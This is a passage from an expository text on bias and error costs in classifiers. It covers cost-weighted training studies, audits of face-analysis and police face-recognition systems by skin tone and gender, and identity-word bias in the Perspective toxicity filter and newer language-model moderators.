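Russell recommends making both the learning algorithm and the classification algorithm sensitive to costs. The obvious way to do this for the learning algorithm is to put the costs into the loss function, so that training penalizes the worst mistakes most heavily. *Misaligned by Design*, a paper by four economists, tests this approach and finds that it can backfire.

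Autor and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, one using neural networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays and the other using vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. In the main experiments, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. For pneumonia, the reasoning is that a missed case can be fatal, while a false alarm is an inconvenience.

They compared two procedures. The first put the weights into the loss function during training. The second trained with plain cross-entropy, then multiplied each finished probability by its class weight and rescaled the results. They repeated each procedure five times and measured both by the weighted loss on test images, where lower is better. They also scored the final decisions by a weighted measure of how often they were correct, where higher is better. The averages were:

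| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Decisions, weights in training | Decisions, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
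| maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adding the weights after training gave a lower loss every time than training with them, even though weighted training had used that loss as its objective. Except for infiltration, the worst run with weights added afterwards beat the best run of weighted training. The final decisions differed much less; for cats, the loss fell by 27% but the decisions improved by only 0.1%. A user might hardly notice the difference, but a system that applies the expected-cost rule depends on good probabilities as well as good top labels.

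Autor and colleagues' explanation is that weighting reduces the benefit, in training, of telling similar cases apart. With a 99-to-1 weighting, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.92 for an X-ray with a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 50% chance. The two patients differ greatly in risk, but the best outputs are close together, so confusing them adds little to the loss.

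Even with this result, developers have reason to consider which errors are worse, because weighted training did significantly better than plain training with no adjustment afterwards. The result also has some earlier support, though not from an independent team. Three of the four economists had already studied pneumonia detection on 112,120 chest X-rays in *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022). They found that the model produced less useful information when the weight on pneumonia was too high. Weights closer to equal worked better for almost any reasonable goal, including goals that treated a missed case as much worse than a false alarm.

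The experiments also differ from the Google case in that each weight applied to a true class, whatever the wrong label was. A weight on "person" would penalize calling a person a tree as heavily as calling a person a gorilla. Autor and colleagues derive a loss function that can distinguish such mistakes, but their experiments don't test it. They also say that weighted training might work better where the initial learning is very easy, because the weights give it more to gain at extreme probabilities. The Google case could be such an exception, because most photos of people are easy to distinguish from photos of gorillas and the decision to show "gorilla" depends on probabilities very close to zero.

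Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, did test penalties for particular pairs, though only on handwritten digits. They trained 90 networks, one for each way of mistaking one digit for another, and penalized that mistake 20 times as heavily as the rest. The average number of these mistakes on the test set fell from 6.67 to 2.57. The overall error rate rose from 3.56% to 3.62%, which is about ten extra errors among 17,500 test images. So a loss function can reduce a specific mix-up while lowering overall accuracy only slightly. But Ho and Wookey compared these networks with ones that ignored the penalties, not with ones that applied them after training, so their result is compatible with that of Autor and colleagues. The penalized mistakes also did not disappear, which is a serious limitation if a single screenshot can cause a scandal.

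#### Costs taken from a tree of labels

Other studies avoid setting the penalty for each kind of mistake by hand. They arrange the labels in a tree, as in a biological classification, and treat a mistake as worse the further apart the correct and predicted labels are. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) proposed two changes to cross-entropy based on such trees and reported that they outperformed the few modern methods then available.

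Karthik and colleagues re-examined these methods and found that they mostly added mild mistakes without removing severe ones. This can lower the average severity of mistakes even as the classifier gets worse. If a classifier makes 10 mistakes of severity 10 and 90 of severity 1, the average severity is 1.9. Adding another 100 mistakes of severity 1 lowers the average to 1.45. Some versions were also very poorly calibrated. One had an average calibration error of 57 percentage points, which temperature scaling reduced to 11. Training normally and applying the expected-cost rule afterwards ranked the labels better, with almost no loss of accuracy.

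Cost-sensitive training does not always reduce accuracy. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (2023) compared earlier methods and found that all except one lost some accuracy in making mistakes milder. The exception, from *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022), trains the network's internal features to follow the class hierarchy.

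A tree would have been a poor guide in Google's case anyway. Karthik and colleagues prove that penalties based on any tree can't change the top label if its probability is above 0.5, so "gorilla" at 0.55, for example, would have stayed first. Worse, a biological tree would count this mistake as one of the mildest, because it puts people and gorillas close together and leaves out the history of racism that makes the label harmful.

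#### What remains of Russell's proposal

The experiments count against one part of Russell's proposal, that learning itself should reflect the costs, but they fit his distinction between perception and decision. A developer can train the classifier to give accurate probabilities and apply the costs when choosing what to show. Changing a cost then doesn't require retraining the classifier, so Google could have raised the cost of a mistaken "gorilla" label on the evening of Alciné's post.

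The experiments do not test the rest of the proposal. Autor and colleagues assume that someone already knows the misclassification costs. Russell's main point is that nobody knows most of them, so he wants the system to query people about them.

### Finding out the costs

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, acknowledges that if uncertainty about a loss can never be resolved, a system can replace it with an average, so the uncertainty alone does not produce new behavior. Suppose designers think there is a 99% chance that calling a person a gorilla is an ordinary mistake with a loss of 1, and a 1% chance that the loss is 100,000. The average is about 1,001, and the system should act as if that were the known loss. A slight suspicion that the mistake is very harmful is therefore enough to keep the label off most doubtful photos.

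But a system that assumed every pair of labels was equally likely to be a disastrous mix-up would be almost useless, because it could show a label only when the probability of any mistake was below 3 in 10,000. The questions let the designers establish that confusing people with gorillas would be disastrous and that mixing up the terrier labels would not.

Asking about 999,000 costs one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 2,800 hours. Russell's example of mistaking a person for an animal suggests a shortcut, since one answer can cover many pairs of labels. With the labels in 20 groups, there are only 380 costs between groups. But a group's shared cost could be wrong for some of the pairs it covers. Some harmful errors would also be missing from the table. Flickr's software put "jungle gym" on photos of concentration camps, and if "concentration camp" isn't in the label set,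 the table has no entry for that error.

Some researchers have tried to learn the costs of different mistakes from people, a method they call metric elicitation. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) notes that people are often inaccurate when they state preferences as absolute numbers, so it asks them which of two classifiers they prefer, given how often each makes each kind of mistake, and works out the costs from their choices. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) tried this with ten people on a two-class task. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, extended a version for more classes to include considerations such as money and delay, but tested it only on synthetic data. This research is still far from handling a photo app with a thousand labels.

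People also disagree about how harmful different errors are. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues studied errors in photo search, such as an oven wrongly detected in a picture of a woman. In one experiment, 100 participants rated from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found different errors. Errors that reinforced a gender stereotype scored 0.62 points higher on average than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points among women and a statistically insignificant 0.18 among men. In a later experiment with 300 people, men rated errors that violated stereotypes as more harmful than ones that reinforced them, while women did the opposite. Men were especially bothered by errors such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man.

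Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these reactions may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give them less weight. So a company can't simply ask users and average the answers. The study also shows that the harm from a mistake can depend on who is in the picture as well as on the label, so a higher threshold for certain labels is too crude a remedy. The study covered only gender, and its results may not carry over to race. It is also not obvious how a scale from 0 to 9 could express that one mistake is a thousand times worse than another, and the "gorilla" decision depends on ratios of that kind.

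## Face analysis software that failed on darker skin

Google never published the figures that would show how much its training photos contributed to the "Gorillas" error. Outsiders have learned much more about face analysis software, because they could run the commercial products on their own photos and count the mistakes for each group.

Complaints about such software predate Google Photos. In December 2009, a Black man and a white woman posted a YouTube video of a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer whose webcam was supposed to follow the user's face. The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam* describes how the camera panned and zoomed to follow the woman but stayed in its default position for the man. According to The Register (2009), HP replied that the software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might have difficulty without enough light on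 the face.

Yonatan Zunger blamed all-white training photos, but HP attributed the problem to contrast and lighting. A rule that looks for contrast can fail on dark skin whatever photos its makers used. Either way, testing the camera on a few Black people in an ordinary room would probably have exposed the problem. HP declined to comment on how it had tested the webcam, according to TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* (January 2010).

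TIME also reported on Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant who had bought a Nikon Coolpix S630 camera with her brother. Whenever they took a smiling portrait of each other, the camera displayed the message "Did someone blink?", though nobody had. The messages stopped when her brother opened his eyes so wide that he looked "bug-eyed". This failure involved eye shape rather than skin color, but it too suggests that the makers had tested too narrow a range of faces. Camera part manufacturers often supply the software to several brands, so one such gap can affect many products.

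### Gender Shades

The two stories don't show how often the software failed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often three commercial products mislabeled faces as male or female. The products were from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two photo collections that researchers used for testing. They sorted the people by the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

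They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. Of the people in the new collection, 46.4% had darker skin.

The products made these errors in April and May 2017:

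| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Error rates of almost 35% are very poor for a choice between two answers, since random guessing would be wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the collection but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each product's errors. The portraits were fairly easy to classify, since most people faced the camera in decent light. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photos.

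Only IBM's product gave confidence scores. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and mostly between about 0.75 and 1 for darker-skinned women. The product classified only 65% of those women correctly, so its scores for them were too high. A customer who trusted every score above 0.75 would have accepted many of the mistakes.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap by looking separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photos had good resolution and the most consistent lighting and poses. The error rates for darker-skinned women were about the same as in the full dataset, from 23.8% for Microsoft to 36.0% for Face++. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on any other South African group.

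Skin tone alone is a weaker explanation than the study's title suggests. Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men. It may have been more likely to label darker faces male, which would lower the error rate for men and raise it for women. Or darker skin may have been correlated with face shapes and hairstyles that were rare in the training data, a possibility Buolamwini and Gebru raise. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites later work by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type had a minimal effect on the classification. If so, brightening the photos would not have helped much, but adding more photos of Black women to the training data might have.

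### How a rare group gets worse accuracy

None of the three companies had disclosed its training data, so the study could not show directly that the data had too few darker-skinned women. But it is well understood how such a shortage would produce these results.

With two groups of people in the training data, A and B, the average loss that training reduces is

L = w_A L_A + w_B L_B

where w is a group's share of the training data and L_A and L_B are the average losses within each group. Suppose group B makes up 4.4% of the data, the share of darker-skinned women in IJB-A. Suppose also that short hair is a good sign that someone in group A is a man, but a poor one in group B. If the classifier relies more on hair length, the loss falls by 0.01 for group A and rises by 0.20 for group B. The average changes by

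0.956 × (−0.01) + 0.044 × 0.20 = −0.0008

This is a slight improvement, so training keeps the change even though it harms a person in group B 20 times as much as it helps a person in group A. If each group made up half the data, the average would rise by 0.095, and training would not keep the change.

A large network can often avoid this trade-off by learning different cues for different groups. But a few examples don't show how much the members of a group vary. The network can get the loss close to zero by learning those particular faces, without learning anything that works for other people. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the extreme example of face recognition software trained on images of only one Black person. The software would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person.

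Developers could still catch the problem in testing, unless the test photos have the same gap. The next table takes the error rates from Gender Shades and works out what each product's overall error rate would have been if the test had contained the four groups in the same proportions as IJB-A:

| Product | Overall error, parliamentarians | Overall error, IJB-A proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 2.2% |
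| Face++ | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 5.1% |

On the IJB-A benchmark, IBM's product would have appeared to be about 95% accurate while misclassifying more than a third of darker-skinned women. Its makers would have had little reason to work on those errors, because halving them would have raised overall accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. Even a developer who checked each group separately would have had only 22 darker-skinned women to test on, out of the 500 people in IJB-A.

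Buolamwini and Gebru mention a face recognition system with 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection that was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The published result had no breakdown by race or gender.

### After the companies were named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had seen the results. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

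The software improved within about a year and a half, so most of the original errors can't have been an unavoidable result of how these women looked in photos. The improvement also supports the training-data explanation, since Microsoft made its gains by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But this was not a controlled experiment. The companies may have changed other parts of their software at the same time, and they knew which kind of test they had failed. The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that naming a company had more effect than publicizing the general problem.

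### Face recognition and the NIST tests

Deciding whether a face is male or female is a different task from recognizing whose face it is. Face recognition software compares two photos, gives them a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can miss a true match or produce a false positive by matching photos of two different people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these systems on large private collections of photos, using country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed NIST's data from March 2025. Among the ten best systems, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for those born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The best system had a false positive rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European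 men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

The most extreme ratios are uncertain because there is less data on narrow groups, and because cameras and labeling errors may differ between countries. According to the review, the chief scientist of one face recognition company put the difference between racial groups at only about 1.5-fold in practice. That is a vendor's private estimate, though, and NIST's tests have continued to show the general pattern. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, still reports more false positives for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with some exceptions.

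Even a low false match rate matters when software searches a large database, because each comparison is another chance of error. NIST gives a simplified example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If comparisons between different women produce one false match in 100,000, a search for a woman who isn't in the database produces 0.2 false matches on average. If comparisons between different men produce one in ten million, the same search for a man produces 0.008. Searches for women produce far more false matches even though the database contains fewer women.

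The two kinds of error also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on photo quality, and underexposing a dark-skinned face makes them more common. Buolamwini and Gebru note that camera makers have often tuned default settings for lighter skin. False positive rates differ between groups even in excellent photos, and NIST says one possible cause is having too few training images of a group. Better lighting might therefore have helped HP's webcam find a face, but it would not stop a system from confusing two well-lit strangers.

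### Police searches in Britain

British police use face recognition to compare photos of unknown suspects with about 19 million photos taken in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests that the government published on December 4, 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results.

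The laboratory tested the software, made by the German company Cognitec, with photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, so the makeup of the database can't explain differences between them. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not in the database, and any match above the threshold was a false positive:

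| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very uncertain, because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate, which suggests that it comes from a single volunteer. At 0.70, the ratio is only about 4 to 1, but half of the searches for Black people produce a false match. The lower threshold looks fairer if only the ratios are compared, although it produces more false matches for everyone.

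The false positive rate for Black people also differed greatly by gender. At 0.80, it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so skin tone again does not fully explain the errors.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test but led to more missed matches, which also varied by race. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. In a criminal investigation, uneven rates of missed matches are probably easier to accept than uneven rates of false matches, because a missed match loses the police a lead, while a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

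Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been false, but nobody has published how many. The loss of correct matches may have been greater than in the laboratory's test, because security footage is usually lower in quality than the volunteers' photos.

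The Home Office has refused to say which threshold the police use now. According to its summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where false positives are common for Asian and Black people. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test database, so the software has many more chances to match a stranger.

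The government's main safeguard is that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match. This must catch some errors, but the Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which people failed to notice many of the software's mistakes. Faces that the software wrongly matches tend to look alike to people as well.

Part of the problem was old software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and planned to test it in early 2026. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group on the same photos when the threshold was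 between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Differences reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter setting, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Large gaps are therefore not inevitable on good photos, but the evaluation did not show how the software will perform on blurred ones.

### Is balanced data enough?

When a group is scarce in the training data, collecting equal numbers of photos from each group helps but often doesn't close the accuracy gap. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a study by the Pew Research Center, which trained several models to identify gender using equal numbers of images of women and men. Every model was still at least somewhat more accurate for one gender than the other.

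Training on equal numbers of faces from each group doesn't guarantee equally useful photos. BUPT-Balancedface, a large training collection, has as many Indian, Asian and African faces as Caucasian ones, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures, the Federation of American Scientists reports. There is also no agreed list of groups to balance. A collection with enough "Asian" faces may have very few from a particular country, and one with enough women and enough dark-skinned people may still have few dark-skinned women. Some groups may also be harder to recognize even with plenty of data, for instance if their members change their hairstyles more often.

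The review also cites experiments in which less balanced training data gave better and less biased results. It concludes that extreme imbalance clearly causes bias, but it is less clear how much of the remaining gap in modern systems comes from the data. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check.

However, companies' efforts to address the problem seem to matter. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of face recognition software from eight companies in NIST's tests. Three companies, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, had reduced their relative gaps by region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, even though overall accuracy in the field was improving. NIST blames differences in false positives partly on training data that isn't diverse, and partly on developers who don't train their algorithms to equalize these rates.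 It advises users to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives instead of relying on an average.

Better test data can also help find the causes. Researchers built most large face collections from internet pictures without asking the people in them. In November 2025, Sony AI released an alternative called FHIBE, which Xiang and colleagues describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in Nature. It has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to this use and were paid. The photos come with detailed notes on each person's appearance and the conditions in which the photo was taken. Using these notes, the researchers traced some models' lower accuracy for people who use "she/her" pronouns to greater variety in their hairstyles, a cause that a count of women and men would not have revealed.

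FHIBE is too small to replace NIST's tests for rare errors. A subgroup of 50 people gives only 1,225 pairs of different people, far too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 15,000.

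## Comment filters that scored identity words as toxic

A text classifier can go wrong when a group's name appears in its training data mostly in insults. This happened with Perspective, a free service for moderating online comments, launched in February 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score for how "toxic" it is. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

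### The early scores

Journalists soon found odd results. The scores below come from MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), published the day after the launch, from Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) and, for "I am a man", from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 13*:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
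|---|---|
| I am a black sex worker | 89% |
| I am a gay black woman | 87% |
| Jews are human | 72% |
| Hitler was an anti-Semite | 70% |
| race war now | 24% |
| The Holocaust never happened | 21% |
| I am a man | 20% |
| You should be made into a lamp | 4% |

(The last sentence alludes to claims about lampshades made from the skin of concentration camp victims. Trolls had been sending it to journalists.)

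The journalists were looking for failures, so the table doesn't show how often Perspective was wrong. But it does show errors in both directions, with high scores for sentences containing words that often appear in abuse and low scores for threats that avoided such words. A call to gas Jews, with "Jews" misspelled, scored 29%, and adding "please" and "thank you" lowered the score to 7%.

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. The blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* complained that Jigsaw had lowered all the scores in its online demo without fundamentally changing the model. That was an outsider's inference, and Jigsaw's researchers were working on the training data.

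### Why the word "gay" raised the score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

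Bayes' rule converts these figures into the chance that a comment is toxic, given that it contains the word:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. For "gay", the formula therefore gives 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for other words. The results are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

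| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

If a classifier's only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", it would minimize its cross-entropy loss by giving a toxicity score of 0.58. A long comment usually has other words that help indicate whether it is toxic, but "I am a gay man" has almost none. A neural network can in principle learn that the same word is an insult in one sentence and a description in another. But only about 640 comments in the collection contained "gay", and Dixon and colleagues think that was too few for the network to learn the difference.

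To fix this, they added harmless sentences containing the affected words until each word's toxic share matched the average for comments of similar length. By the figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 sentences. They took the sentences from Wikipedia articles, which are rarely abusive, so they didn't have to label them all by hand. They added 4,620 in total, less than 4% of the original collection. For comparison, they also trained a version with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages.

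They tested each version on 77,000 sentences built from templates such as "I am a ___" and "I hate all ___", filled with different identity words. For each word, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up these differences. The targeted sentences reduced this total by 29% and the equivalent total for missed toxic sentences by 16%. The random sentences raised the false positive total by 5%.

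The fix hardly changed performance on ordinary comments. Dixon and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, which fell from 0.960 to 0.959. A developer who looked only at AUC on ordinary comments would have had no reason to make the fix.

The method works only for words somebody thinks to check. It also does little for a word such as "black", which was only slightly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. After Jigsaw had applied such fixes, Perspective still scored "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" at 32%, compared with 3% for the same sentence with "French man", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*.

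### Comparing scores across groups

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, and each website using Perspective chooses its own. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed three versions of AUC that need no threshold. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment in the comparison scores higher than every non-toxic one, and random scores give 0.5.

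- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that all mention a particular group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with non-toxic comments that do. A low value is a sign of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value is a sign of missed abuse.

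Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| mentions the group | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.70 |
| doesn't mention the group | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.30 |

Among the comments that mention the group, both toxic ones score higher than both non-toxic ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares toxic comments that don't mention the group, which score 0.60 and 0.80, with non-toxic comments that do, which score 0.50 and 0.70. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, but 0.60 is below 0.70, so the AUC is 0.75. A website that wants to catch the toxic comment at 0.60 must also flag the harmless one at 0.70. Yet the AUC for all eight comments is 15/16, or 0.94, and it would be closer to 1 if fewer of them mentioned the group.

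On the template sentences, the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", so a harmless sentence with that word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. For "gay" the value was 0.57. In the sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless examples, the values were 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay". The subgroup AUC for both words was already 0.98 in the first version, so checking each group in isolation would have missed the problem.

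The improvement was smaller on real comments. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had people label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. The new version did better on short comments, where the bias had been worst, but its results across all comments changed much less. Even among short comments, scores did not improve for those about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had not added harmless examples.

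### What the raters were judging

These measurements treat the raters' labels as correct. But Jigsaw wanted to know whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, and the labels only record the raters' opinions of the comment. They are a proxy for the harm, much as some hospital software uses spending as a proxy for illness.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out several problems with how Perspective defines and measures toxicity. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but its instructions let raters apply the label if either was true. It is also doubtful that rude comments drive people away. The paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that such posts keep some readers engaged.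 Perspective also scores a sentence without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what.

The missing context matters a great deal for African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. The paper also studies two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train such filters.

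Sap et al. (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets. It wrongly labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what they call White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because raters had marked most of those tweets as offensive, which left few inoffensive ones to get wrong. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared the two kinds of English using five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all five.

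Sap and colleagues then tested whether context changes the labels. They asked paid raters about 1,351 tweets, with different raters for each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by software, with instructions to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The last group received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

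| Extra information | Could offend anyone | Offends the rater |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Every difference from the first row is statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the labels depend partly on what raters know about the author. As in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, collecting more labels from the same kind of raters would not remove the bias.

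The experiment doesn't establish which labels are right. About 75% of the raters were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't test whether a classifier trained on the new labels would do better. Still, the share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when raters knew the likely dialect, which makes such ratings an unreliable basis for deleting someone's comment.

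Raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to dialect. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Some of the people whose harmless comments Perspective flagged may therefore want stricter filtering of abuse, and loosening the filter for everyone would not serve them well.

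### What is replacing Perspective

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. The company says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone product of this kind. In 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to a Jigsaw press release.

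Websites are turning to large language models, which can follow a moderation policy written in ordinary language. In a support thread for the forum software Discourse, for instance, one participant recommended a feature that sorts posts with a language model and can be adapted to each community's needs. In principle, such a model can take account of dialect, quotation and the rest of the conversation, if the website supplies them.

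Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four language models built for moderation and four general-purpose ones on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it to express pride or belonging. No model reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Explaining the difference between the two uses in the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

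Some of the moderation models report only whether a text is unsafe. Chance and Chang counted every such flag as a judgment that the slur was an insult, though a model could flag a post for some other reason. The general-purpose models, which included GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, were old or small by late 2026 standards, so the best current models may do better.

Identity words still seem to matter as well. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three moderation models on sentences from the web. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (those who are not transgender):

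| Model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
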